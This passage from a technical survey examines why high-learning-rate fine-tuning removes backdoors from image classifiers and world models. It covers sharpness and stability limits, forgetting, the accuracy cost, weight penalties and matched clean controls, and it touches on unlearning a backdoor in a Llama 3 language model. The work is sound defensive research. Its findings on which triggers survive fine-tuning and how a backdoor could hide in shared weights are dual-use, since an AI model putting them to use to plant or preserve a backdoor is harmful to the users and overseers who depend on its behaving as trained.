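BadNets fits the theory, and the effect is large. WaNet changes only slightly. Blended doesn't fit well, because its ordinary version survived fine-tuning better than any of the flattened ones. Flatness can clearly help a backdoor survive, but it doesn't explain why Blended is so much harder to remove than BadNets in the first place.

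### Sharpness and the stability limit

Curvature also limits how large a learning rate can be before training becomes unstable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, derive the limit for a loss shaped like a perfect bowl. Take a single weight at some distance from the minimum, and call the curvature a and the learning rate η. The gradient is a times the distance, so one step of gradient descent gives

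new distance = (1 − ηa) × old distance

If ηa is between 0 and 2, the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1 and the weight moves closer to the minimum. If ηa is more than 2, the factor is below −1. Each step then overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Training is stable only while

curvature < 2 / learning rate

With many weights, gradient descent is stable only if the curvature in the steepest direction, which is the usual measure of sharpness, stays below 2 divided by the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and gradient descent converges. At 0.11, the limit is 18.2, so it diverges along the steep direction while still converging along the gentle one. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit. In its standard form, with the common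 setting of 0.9, the limit is 3.8 divided by the learning rate.

Whether this matters for backdoors depends on how sharp backdoored networks are. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, measured the largest curvature of the clean loss in PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, using clean images amounting to about 1% of the training set.

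| Backdoor | Curvature before | Curvature after, whole network | ASR after, whole network | Curvature after, last layer only | ASR after, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 4.4 | 4.9% | 556.1 | 98.3% |
| Blended | 715.5 | 4.7 | 4.8% | 541.7 | 97.3% |
| Trojan | 616.3 | 3.4 | 3.8% | 613.0 | 96.3% |
| Dynamic | 564.2 | 2.3 | 4.7% | 446.5 | 93.6% |

All four backdoors had an ASR of 100% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in exactly the cases where the curvature collapsed. Karim and colleagues conclude that a backdoored network sits in a sharper minimum than a clean one, because it has to fit two kinds of data, and that moving it to a smoother minimum removes the backdoor.

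At a learning rate of 0.01, the stability condition limits curvature to 200, so all four networks started well above the limit. At 0.001 the limit is 2,000, and all four would have been stable. Without momentum, the highest stable rate for each network is 2 divided by its curvature, which gives rates between about 0.0028 and 0.0035. With a momentum of 0.9, the highest stable rates are between about 0.0053 and 0.0067. These are close to the rate of about 0.005 at which Chen and colleagues began to see a noticeable change. They used different networks and studied watermarks, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect from the stability condition.

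The last-layer result may also fit this explanation. Karim and colleagues think the failure occurred because plain gradient descent on a single layer is likely to get stuck in a poor minimum. Another possibility is that the steepest directions mostly involve the earlier layers. If so, freezing those layers kept the weights from moving in these directions, and a rate of 0.01 would have been stable. Changing the last layer alone can work, since the group's own method, which adjusts each step to the curvature, removed all four backdoors that way.

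The stability condition may also explain why fine-tuning at the original learning rate does so little to disable the trigger. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays there. When they cut the rate from 0.01 to about 0.0067, sharpness immediately started rising again. A network that finishes training at a low rate can therefore settle in a very sharp minimum, if that minimum is stable at that rate. Fine-tuning at the same rate, as in the 2018 watermark study and apparently in the conventional baseline of Sha and colleagues, does not push the network out of the minimum.

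This explanation calls for some caution. On a perfect bowl, a learning rate above the limit makes the weights diverge forever, but real networks don't do that. In one run at a rate of 0.01, Cohen and colleagues saw the weights oscillate more and more widely after the sharpness crossed the limit, until the training loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then started falling again, though unevenly. The sharpness stayed just above the limit, so the network hadn't jumped to a much flatter region.

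Their experiments also used the whole training set for every step. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the limit as universal for such full-batch training, whereas *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that large networks often exceed it without becoming unstable. Backdoor defences instead use small batches. Cohen and colleagues point out that small-batch training doesn't hold sharpness at any particular value, although larger rates and smaller batches tend to keep it lower. This may partly explain why the fine-tuned networks of Karim and colleagues ended with a sharpness of 2 to 5, when the limit only required it to be below 200.

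Networks without backdoors can also be sharp. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the sharpness of a clean CIFAR-10 network would rise from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 if it were trained with infinitely small steps. That peak is about three times the highest value in the table above. Karim and colleagues report only one learning rate in this experiment, so it can't show that a lower one would have failed. The curvature and the ASR could both have fallen because the weights moved a long way.

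The argument also doesn't explain why a network loses the backdoor as it leaves its minimum. The curvatures in the table belong to the clean loss, so they can explain only why it leaves. Instability probably makes the network misclassify clean images, so that its errors and gradients become large again and change many weights at once, including ones that the backdoor relies on.

*BaDExpert* (2023), a method for detecting triggered inputs, provides some evidence of such a disruption. In one step, it weakens the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 for CIFAR-10. This worked best when clean accuracy first collapsed to about 0% for an epoch or two and then recovered. The collapse can be shorter, though, because in most of the standalone tests of super-fine-tuning, clean accuracy was back at its original level when Sha and colleagues measured it after the first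 epoch.

### Forgetting

The recovery of clean accuracy leads to the third explanation, catastrophic forgetting, which is the tendency of neural networks that learn one task after another to lose the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues based their method on this tendency, since their fine-tuning data left out the watermark.

The convex theorem in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* makes this idea precise. The attacker minimises

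α × backdoor loss + (1 − α) × clean loss

where α is the poisoning rate. The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards in every direction by at least some minimum amount. Call these minimum curvatures σ_p for the backdoor loss and σ_b for the clean loss. Strong convexity also guarantees that there is exactly one best clean network. The poisoned network can't be further from it than

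α × G / (α σ_p + (1 − α) σ_b)

where G is the steepness of the backdoor loss at the best clean network. If both minimum curvatures are 1 and G is 10, a poisoning rate of 10% puts the poisoned network at most 1 unit away, and a rate of 20% at most 2 units.

The defender then fine-tunes on clean data with a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t. According to the theorem, the network comes within a distance ε of the best clean one after

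α × γ_p / (ε × (α σ_p + (1 − α) σ_b)) steps

where γ_p is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss. If γ_p is 10, the minimum curvatures are again 1 and ε is 0.01, this gives 100 steps at a poisoning rate of 10% and 200 steps at 20%.

The paper's corollary, that no other schedule converges faster, does not hold in general. A schedule of this kind is about as good as any when each step uses a small random batch, but a well-chosen constant rate converges faster when each step uses the exact gradient.

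The theorem doesn't cover deep networks because they have no single best setting of the weights. They usually have far more weights than the training data can determine, so many settings fit the clean images equally well, and only some of these respond to the trigger. A backdoored network that classifies every clean image correctly may already be at a minimum of the clean loss, where there is no gradient to move it to another minimum. Under strong convexity, fine-tuning would shrink any trace of the backdoor in the weights, but in a deep network the trace can remain because it can lie in a direction where the clean loss is flat.

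The paper's own experiments depart from the theorem on one point, the effect of the poisoning rate. Small image networks were repeatedly updated on clean data that changed slowly, for instance through shifts in colour, and the backdoor's durability was measured by the number of updates before the ASR fell below 50%. By the theorem, a higher poisoning rate should make a backdoor last longer. It did at first, but as the rate rose further the backdoor lasted for fewer updates, and eventually for none. This happened with all three attacks on both datasets, and the paper leaves the reason open.

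The experiments also compared a higher learning rate with longer training. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survival to zero updates for every attack. Increasing the training from 5 to 20 epochs per update had very little effect, and the paper suggests that the weights may have been stuck in a local minimum. This is some evidence that large steps have an effect that extra small steps lack. But the comparison was far from even, because the rate went up a hundredfold and the number of epochs only fourfold.

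If forgetting works by damaging everything and then repairing the clean task, a high learning rate should also harm a network without a backdoor. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested this on world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, so the agent can practise inside them. The backdoor makes the agent fail when the trigger appears. The study fine-tuned poisoned models and matched clean controls in the same way, trained a new agent in each, and recorded the agent's score with and without the trigger.

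| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned model: score without trigger / with trigger | Clean control: score without trigger / with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 / 17 | 957 / 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 / 65 | 863 / 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 / 670 | 156 / 121 |
| Low | 0.0001 | 964 / 49 | 957 / 954 |
| Low | 0.001 | 959 / 120 | 890 / 865 |
| Low | 0.003 | 52 / 59 | 51 / 43 |

At the highest rate, the trigger made no real difference to the poisoned model, but the clean control had also lost most of its ability, so the damage was general. With full data, the poisoned model recovered to about two thirds of its original score. With little data, neither model recovered, and the trigger made no difference only because the agent was already failing at everything. Oddly, the clean control did much worse than the poisoned model with full data, though chance could explain some of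 that gap because each score comes from one newly trained agent.

Forgetting accounts for the clean task returning without the backdoor, but it does not establish whether the initial damage comes from how far the weights move or from unstable training.

### A toy example

A simple calculation can show how the learning rate and the number of steps interact. Suppose the backdoor consists of a displacement of the weights away from the best clean network, and that this displacement can be split into separate directions, each with its own curvature in the clean loss. The numbers are invented and don't come from a real network. After each step, the displacement in one direction is multiplied by

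1 − learning rate × curvature

On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256, fine-tuning for 100 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001 takes 19,600 steps. The first ten epochs of super-fine-tuning take 1,960 steps, but at an average learning rate of about 0.05.

In a gentle direction with a curvature of 0.01, each step at a learning rate of 0.001 multiplies the displacement by 0.99999, so 82% of it remains after 19,600 steps. At a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies it by 0.9995, and 38% remains after 1,960 steps. The larger learning rate removes much more of the backdoor in a tenth as many steps.

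There is nothing special about the large steps here. As long as each one changes the displacement only slightly, the share that remains is close to

e^(−curvature × summed learning rate)

where the summed learning rate is the total of the rates of all the steps. It is 19.6 for the longer run and about 98 for the shorter one. A run at 0.001 would also leave 38% if it continued for 98,000 steps.

Step size matters in a steep direction. If the curvature is 30, the stability limit on the learning rate is 2/30, or about 0.067. At a rate of 0.001, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.97, so it shrinks smoothly. At 0.1, each step multiplies it by −2, and after ten steps it is 1,024 times as large. On a real network, the clean loss would spike long before then. Super-fine-tuning peaks at 0.1 and spends about a third of each cycle above the limit, although its average rate is 0.05. A constant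 rate of 0.05 would be stable, so two runs with the same summed learning rate can behave quite differently.

In a direction with zero curvature, the multiplier is always 1, so the whole displacement remains. Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step in proportion to the learning rate, would reduce it. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* uses a weight decay of 0.0005 in its experiments. At that strength, a summed learning rate of 98 would shrink a weight by about 5% if nothing else changed it.

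In real networks, unlike in the toy example, the directions interact and their curvatures change during training. Instability in a steep direction can change the slope in directions that used to be flat, and this could be the main way that a high learning rate removes a backdoor.

### Are the large steps necessary?

The toy example uses the same summed learning rates as the experiments. The learning rates in the first ten epochs of super-fine-tuning add up to about five times the total for 100 epochs at 0.001. Super-fine-tuning therefore has both larger steps and a larger total than conventional fine-tuning. If it removes a backdoor that conventional fine-tuning leaves in place, either difference could be responsible.

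The summed learning rate is only a rough measure of how far the weights move, since that also depends on the gradients and on whether successive steps cancel out. But when the steps are small and stable, a run with twice as many steps at half the rate follows almost the same path to almost the same place. Cohen and colleagues plot sharpness against the summed learning rate, which they call time. If two runs with equal sums end up with different backdoor behaviour, the size of the steps must have mattered.

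Sha and colleagues unintentionally come close to comparing large and small steps whose learning rates have the same sum. One epoch at a constant rate of 0.1 is 196 steps, which gives a sum of 19.6, the same as 100 epochs at 0.001. They report that the rate of 0.1 removes the backdoor immediately, while conventional fine-tuning left Blended with an ASR of 0.978 after 100 epochs. This seems to favour large steps. However, they don't name the attack used in the constant-rate test in the text, and in that test the network also gradually forgot the trigger over 100 epochs at 0.001, so equal sums may have had similar results. If conventional fine-tuning actually ran at 0.0001, its sum would be only about 2.

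In their experiments with less clean data, super-fine-tuning removed Blended from CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training set but not with 10%. Less data also means fewer steps in each epoch. If the batch size stayed at 256 and the learning rate still took 500 steps to reach its peak, the ten-epoch high-rate phase would last only 200 steps on 10% of the data and end before the rate got halfway to 0.1. The table shows what this implies for Blended on CIFAR-10. It omits the second phase, which adds little.

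| Fine-tuning | Highest rate reached | Summed learning rate | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, all data, 100 epochs | 0.001 or 0.0001 | 19.6 or 2.0 | 0.978 |
| Super-fine-tuning, 10% of data | 0.04 | 4 | 0.954 |
| Super-fine-tuning, 20% of data | 0.08 | 16 | 0.044 |
| Super-fine-tuning, all data | 0.1 | 98 | about 0.08 |

If conventional fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.0001, the summed learning rate is enough to explain every row, because the backdoor survives sums of 2 and 4 and disappears at 16 and above. If it used 0.001, a sum of 19.6 failed to remove the backdoor even though a sum of 16 removed it, so the larger steps must have had an effect of their own. The conclusion depends on this rate, which the paper reports inconsistently. The reconstructed sums also assume that the schedule didn't change with the amount of data.

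Sha and colleagues also found that raising the peak to 0.3 made the defence work with 10% of the data. For Blended on CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 0.988 to 0.004. Under the same assumptions, the higher peak would have tripled both the highest learning rate reached (from 0.04 to 0.12) and the summed learning rate (from 4 to 12).

Two other studies varied the learning rate but kept the other settings fixed, so a tenfold higher rate also meant a tenfold higher sum of learning rates over all training steps. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of the rate from that of the sum. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tried four rates in a defence that includes fine-tuning. A rate of 0.001 failed against the Blended and LF attacks, while the default of 0.01 worked best. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter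 Llama 3 language model to drop one known backdoor, and other backdoors weakened more as the rate went up.

Measuring how long a backdoor lasts can roughly get around this. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports such measurements for federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and combine the results. Raising the honest participants' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 coincided with a drop of up to 79.8% in the backdoor's lifespan. If only the summed learning rate mattered, a tenfold higher rate should shorten the lifespan by 90%. The actual drop was smaller, so there is no sign that large steps weaken the backdoor more, relative to their size, than small ones. The evidence is indirect because honest training at the higher rate also made the backdoor weaker at its peak, and combining many models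 is quite different from fine-tuning one.

A direct test would be to continue conventional fine-tuning at 0.001 until its summed learning rate reached 98, which takes 500 epochs with the full CIFAR-10 training set. If the Blended attack still worked, large steps would have an effect that small ones can't. If the attack no longer worked, total movement would be enough to remove it, and the main advantage of a high rate would be speed. A third run of ten epochs at a constant 0.05 would have the same sum without the peaks, and would show whether briefly crossing a stability limit makes a difference.

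The runs would need the same data, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Recording the sharpness and the actual distance from the starting weights throughout would also help, since equal sums don't guarantee equal distances. So would giving a matched clean control the same treatment. Even if the 500-epoch run removed the backdoor, few defenders would want to use it, because it takes two and a half times as many epochs as the original training.

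## What does it cost in clean accuracy, and how can the rate be chosen?

High-rate fine-tuning damages the whole network, then uses clean data to restore the behaviour the user wants. The loss in clean accuracy is the damage that remains, so it depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has.

### Less data, higher cost

Super-fine-tuning with its usual peak learning rate of 0.1 seems to reduce clean accuracy very little. Sha and colleagues ran it on subsets of the CIFAR-10 training set ranging from 10% to 100%, and clean accuracy stayed high throughout. At 10%, though, the Blended backdoor survived in a network with 91.9% clean accuracy.

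With only a tenth of the training data, the defence worked at a peak learning rate of 0.3, but clean accuracy on the Blended network fell to 88.1%, about 5.6 points below the 93.7% reached after super-fine-tuning on the full training set. Most of that loss appeared only once the rate was high enough for the defence to work.

Sha and colleagues recommend a peak learning rate of 0.1 for defenders with plenty of data and suggest about 0.3 for those with little. A defender who chose between the two by clean accuracy would choose the wrong one here, because the network with the higher accuracy, 91.9%, still has a working backdoor.

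Chen and colleagues measured the loss of clean accuracy in more detail, for watermarks. The table shows clean accuracy for networks with the text-stamp watermark, which works like an ordinary backdoor trigger. High-rate fine-tuning removed the watermark from every network listed. ImageNet32 is a shrunken version of ImageNet, a very large photograph collection. The network here covers 500 of its classes.

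| Dataset | Share of training set | Original network | After high-rate fine-tuning | New network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 93.2% | 92.1% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 73.8% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet32 | 10% | 60.3% | 51.1% | 36.1% |
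| ImageNet32 | 50% | 60.3% | 58.8% | 53.6% |

For both CIFAR datasets, 20% of the training set is 10,000 images. Fine-tuning on them lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 of these images per class, and by 5.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 per class. On ImageNet32, fine-tuning on 10% of the training set, about 64,000 images or 130 per class, lowered it by 9.2 points. The number of images per class is therefore probably a better guide to the loss in accuracy than the total number, although harder tasks may also lose more for other reasons.

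The loss in clean accuracy also depended on the kind of watermark. With 20% of CIFAR-100, it ranged from 2.0 points for adversarial images to 6.0 points for ordinary images with wrong labels.

### When is it better to start again?

A defender with clean data could train a new network instead, so high-rate fine-tuning is worth doing only if it gives a more accurate network or takes much less computing time.

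On CIFAR-100, the defence's accuracy advantage over training a new network was 12.2 points with 20% of the data, but only 2.5 points with 80%. On CIFAR-10 with 80%, the advantage was half a point. With plenty of data, the defence loses little accuracy, but a new network does almost as well, so the main reason left to use the defence is that it saves time.

If the learning rate is so high that the early steps destroy everything the network has learned, the rest of the run amounts to training from scratch, and fine-tuning loses its advantage. Chen and colleagues warn against setting the rate that high.

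Sha and colleagues don't seem to have reached that point with the peak of 0.3. Their Blended network ended at 88.1% after fine-tuning on 5,000 images, while a new network that Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 images reached 87.4%. The two groups used slightly different architectures, but a new network trained on only 5,000 images would presumably have done worse than 88.1%.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the original network. Chen and colleagues adapted watermarked networks to STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. A network first trained on CIFAR-10 reached 82.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 83.0% with the high rate, so removing the watermark did not reduce accuracy. A network first trained on ImageNet32 reached about 93% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 88.9% with the high rate. It had learned much more that was useful for STL-10, and the high rate destroyed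 some of it. Its accuracy was still far above the 66% that a new network reached.

### Protecting the weights that matter

To reduce the cost, Chen and colleagues adapted elastic weight consolidation, a method for helping a network remember old tasks while it learns a new one. It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the task worth keeping:

new loss = clean loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

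Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how important the weight is, and the sum runs over all the weights.

The importance Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, and is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the network's predictions. For each image, a label is drawn at random according to the network's own predicted probabilities. Fᵢ is the average, over many images, of the squared derivative of that label's log-probability with respect to the weight.

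Suppose λ is 10 and fine-tuning moves two weights by 0.1 each. A weight with an importance of 1 adds 10/2 × 1 × 0.1² = 0.05 to the loss. A weight with an importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0005, so it can move much further before the penalty matters.

Ideally, the importance values would come from the original training data for the network's task. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't have that data, so they estimate the values from the clean fine-tuning images. Because those images contain no triggers, a weight that matters only for the watermark gets a low importance value, and the penalty leaves it free to change.

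The high learning rate creates a complication. In plain gradient descent, the penalty pulls a weight back towards its starting value by

learning rate × λ × Fᵢ × (distance from the starting value)

at each step. If the first three factors multiply to more than 1, the pull overshoots, and above 2 it becomes unstable in the same way as the bowl-shaped loss. Chen and colleagues scale the importance values so that the largest is 1, then cap them at 1/(λ × learning rate). With the cap, the penalty can return a weight to its starting value in one step but can't push it past. At a learning rate of 0.05 and a λ of 100, for example, the cap would be 0.2.

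With 20% of CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy from 68.9% to 71.8% for the text-stamp watermark, recovering 2.9 of the 5.0 points lost. For the adversarial watermark, it recovered 0.3 of the 2.0 points lost.

If the classifier and the backdoor rely on the same weights, the method protects the backdoor along with the classifier. It still removed the watermarks in the watermark tests, where watermark accuracy always ended below the limit, but an attacker could try to make the backdoor share more weights with the classifier.

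### Labels from the suspect network

The other remedy makes up for the shortage of labelled images with unlabelled ones, which are easy to collect. Chen and colleagues had the watermarked network label a large number of these and added them to the fine-tuning data. For the CIFAR tests, they used either 100,000 unlabelled images from STL-10 or the ImageNet32 images without their labels.

Many of these photographs show things outside the network's classes, so the assigned labels can be meaningless. The labels are still useful because they record how the original network responds to a wide range of images. Training on them encourages the fine-tuned network to respond the same way.

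The table compares the two remedies for the text-stamp watermark. The figures for self-labelled images on CIFAR use the STL-10 photographs.

| Dataset and share of training set | Original network | High rate alone | With weight penalty | With self-labelled images | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 93.2% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 92.8% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.0% | not reported |
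| ImageNet32, 10% | 60.3% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 56.0% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet32, 50% | 60.3% | 58.8% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

Chen and colleagues left out the combination of remedies on CIFAR because it performed about as well as the self-labelled images alone. On ImageNet32, the combination always helped, and with half the labelled data it recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The weight penalty becomes more competitive as labelled data increases, probably because more images give a better estimate of which weights matter.

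Self-labelled images also helped the classes that fine-tuning had damaged most. In one CIFAR-100 test, the five least accurate classes after high-rate fine-tuning averaged 39.0%. The same classes averaged 42.0% with the weight penalty and 50.8% with self-labelled images. Some of that improvement would be expected anyway, because classes picked for a bad result in one run tend to do better in another. But self-labelled images raised accuracy by 11.8 points in these classes, compared with 4.5 points over all the classes, which suggests that an average can hide severe damage to a few classes.

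Fine-tuning can work without labelled images. In the best case on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues came within 0.3 percentage points of the original accuracy this way. On CIFAR-100, the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.6 points, even with the better of the two image collections for each watermark, although they write that accuracy can come within one point of the original on both datasets.

Using labels from a suspect network could pass on its backdoor. Chen and colleagues found some sign of this, as training on the network's full numerical outputs instead of just its chosen labels tended to give higher watermark accuracy, so they used only the labels. If the collected photographs contained the trigger, the suspect network would also give them the attacker's label, and fine-tuning would reinforce the backdoor.

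The same labels can help train a new network, which starts from random weights and so could pick up the backdoor only through the labels. With 20% of CIFAR-100, a new network trained on the labelled images and the self-labelled ImageNet32 images reached 68.1% accuracy, close to the 68.9% for high-rate fine-tuning alone. On ImageNet32, with 10% of the labelled data, this approach reached only 39.4%, compared with 51.1% for high-rate fine-tuning.

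### Comparing rates after another repair step

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, report a useful comparison of fine-tuning rates, but in their defence fine-tuning comes last. The full procedure, for a defender with 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the network to get clean images wrong until its accuracy falls to 10%, and record how far each weight moves.
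2. Go back to the original network, select the 15% of neurons whose weights moved most in the copy, and set the 70% of their weights that moved most to zero.
3. Fine-tune the network on the clean images for 20 epochs, with a penalty on large gradients.

The table shows the result at four fine-tuning rates, averaged over eight attacks and for Blended alone.

| Fine-tuning rate | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: ASR |
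|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.3% | 97.3% | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 91.8% | 15.4% | 92.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.2% |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 2.2% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 6.7% | 74.8% | 0.6% |

A rate of 0.01 looks best, but the results don't show that fine-tuning at this rate removes these backdoors. Setting the weights to zero had already reduced Blended's ASR to 0 and its clean accuracy to 82.7%. Fine-tuning then restored clean accuracy but brought a little of the backdoor back, so the ASR column shows how much returned at each rate. In the same set of experiments, fine-tuning at 0.01 without the earlier steps left Blended with an ASR of 96.1%.

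At a learning rate of 0.01, average clean accuracy is slightly above the undefended average, even though clean accuracy on the Blended network fell by 1.9 points. The average rose mainly because fine-tuning repaired the network that the SIG attack had damaged, raising its accuracy from 84.5% to 90.4%. SIG is an image attack that this report's other comparisons don't include.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the network probably had too little training to recover, because 20 epochs on 2,500 images in batches of 256 amount to only 200 steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network couldn't properly relearn its normal task.

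At a learning rate of 0.01, average clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.4% when the clean data was reduced from 10% of the training set to 0.5% (250 images). The average ASR was about 3% in both cases. Judged by ASR alone, a defence can therefore appear equally effective at every data size.

### What does a matched clean control add?

At the rate of 0.1, the network with the Trojan backdoor had an ASR of 32.9% and a clean accuracy of 73.8%. A network without a backdoor that had the same clean accuracy, with its errors spread evenly over the classes, would have an ASR of about 2.9%. The trigger could still have been working, or the damaged network could have been assigning too many images of every kind to the target class, and ASR alone can't distinguish the two.

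A matched clean control, which is a network without a backdoor that goes through the same fine-tuning, can help distinguish a surviving backdoor from general damage. If the control also assigned a third of triggered images to the target class, the result would reflect general damage.

In the world-model experiments, fine-tuning at the highest rate with full data stopped the trigger from working, and the poisoned model kept about two thirds of its score. The clean control kept less than a fifth of its score after the same treatment. High-rate fine-tuning can therefore do far more harm to a healthy model than to a poisoned one, which the poisoned model's score alone would not show.

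*When the World Lies* doesn't report the spread of these scores. In its main experiments, agents trained on clean models for the same task had scores with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Variation of that size can't explain the gap of nearly 500 points between the poisoned model and the control, but scores may vary much more after aggressive fine-tuning.

A control can also show how much harm the trigger does without a backdoor. The study included a planner that uses a world model to move a simulated robot arm to a target. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's chosen action, a measure similar to ASR, from 95% to 39%. But the planner still succeeded in only 8% of triggered attempts, compared with 81% of clean ones.

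When the researchers applied the same trigger to a clean model after fine-tuning, success fell from 81% to 52%. The coloured patch evidently disrupted the planner even without a backdoor. If the two effects add up, about 29 points of the 73-point drop came from the patch and 44 from the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on image models, applying their full defence to networks without a backdoor. It did little harm to clean accuracy, which is reassuring about their default settings but doesn't show what a rate of 0.1 would do to such networks.

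Controls would also help in assessing side effects other than lost accuracy. In tests by Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning made membership inference less accurate on the BadNets network, but Anti-Backdoor Learning raised the accuracy of membership inference on the Blended network from 76.5% to 81.5%. Without a matched clean control, it is unclear whether super-fine-tuning improved privacy by removing the backdoor or by reducing overfitting.

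That privacy test also used the whole training set for fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that a defender who trains repeatedly on a few thousand private images would make those images easier to identify.

### Choosing a rate without the trigger

The defender can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, so the rate chosen for the best final accuracy is likely to be too low. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a rate of 0.001 gave the highest average clean accuracy, but its average ASR was more than three times that of 0.01.

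Chen and colleagues instead choose an initial rate that considerably lowers training and test accuracy within the first few steps, but still lets the network recover by the end of the run. The initial drop suggests that the weights have moved a long way, and the recovery shows that the rate wasn't so high that the network had to relearn everything.

To apply the rule, a defender could set aside some clean images and try several initial rates, each on a fresh copy of the suspect network. They would need to measure accuracy every few steps, because a brief drop can be over by the end of the first epoch. If accuracy barely changes, the rate is probably too low. If it drops and never properly recovers, the rate is too high for the available data, or the schedule doesn't lower it soon enough.

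With little data, even measuring the cost is difficult. Suppose the defender sets aside 500 of 2,500 images and the network classifies 90% of them correctly. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 2.6 points higher or lower. Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a loss of one point would still be hard to detect. Setting aside more images would help, at the price of leaving fewer for the repair.

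The rule also doesn't specify how large the initial drop should be. Chen and colleagues ask only for a considerable one, while *BaDExpert* got its best results when clean accuracy fell almost to zero. Chen and colleagues also tuned the rate for each kind of watermark, so the published results may benefit from information that a real defender lacks.

A drop in clean accuracy shows that fine-tuning has disturbed the weights used for clean images, but not that it has changed the weights behind the backdoor enough. When the poisoned world model was fine-tuned with full data at a rate of 0.001, it ended with a clearly lower score on normal inputs, yet the trigger still made the agent fail. World models differ a good deal from image classifiers, but this result shows that substantial damage to normal performance doesn't guarantee that the backdoor has gone.

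The recovery can't provide that guarantee either, since a network with a working backdoor can be perfectly accurate on clean images. When data is scarce, there may be no rate that both removes the backdoor and allows a full recovery. The defender then has to accept a loss of accuracy without knowing whether the backdoor is gone. The accuracy of a new network trained on the same data is a useful lower limit, because if the fine-tuned network is no more accurate, the new one is the safer choice.

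A defender could also plant their own backdoor in a copy of the suspect network and look for a rate that removes it. This would give them an ASR to measure, but the same rate might not remove the attacker's backdoor. Plain fine-tuning at 0.01 reduced BadNets to an ASR of 1.5% but left Blended almost intact, so a defender who had tested that rate on a BadNets trigger would have thought it was high enough.

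## Which image backdoors survive, and do other changes to fine-tuning work better?

Some backdoors withstand plain fine-tuning, which minimises only the loss on clean data, far better than others. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned PreAct-ResNet18 networks on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. Wei and colleagues later ran a similar test with the settings that *BackdoorBench* recommends. The table gives the ASR after plain fine-tuning for six attacks in both studies, all at a poisoning rate of 10%.

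| Backdoor | ASR, Zhu and colleagues | ASR, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 1.3% | 17.1% |
| Input-Aware | 65.9% | 1.7% |
| Blended | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| SSBA | 90.0% | 74.8% |
| LF | 93.9% | 78.4% |

Blended, SSBA and LF survive in both studies, and BadNets doesn't. Trigger size alone doesn't explain the difference. BadNets uses a small patch and the other three change the whole image, but WaNet also changes the whole image and mostly disappears.

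The results for plain fine-tuning are also erratic. Input-Aware's ASR after fine-tuning was 66% in one study and 2% in the other, with the same architecture and the same amount of clean data. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the Trojan backdoor's ASR was 35.5% after fine-tuning on 2,500 images but 99.6% after 5,000. More clean data shouldn't protect a backdoor, so chance probably explains much of that gap, and a difference of 20 points between two plain fine-tuning results may mean very little.

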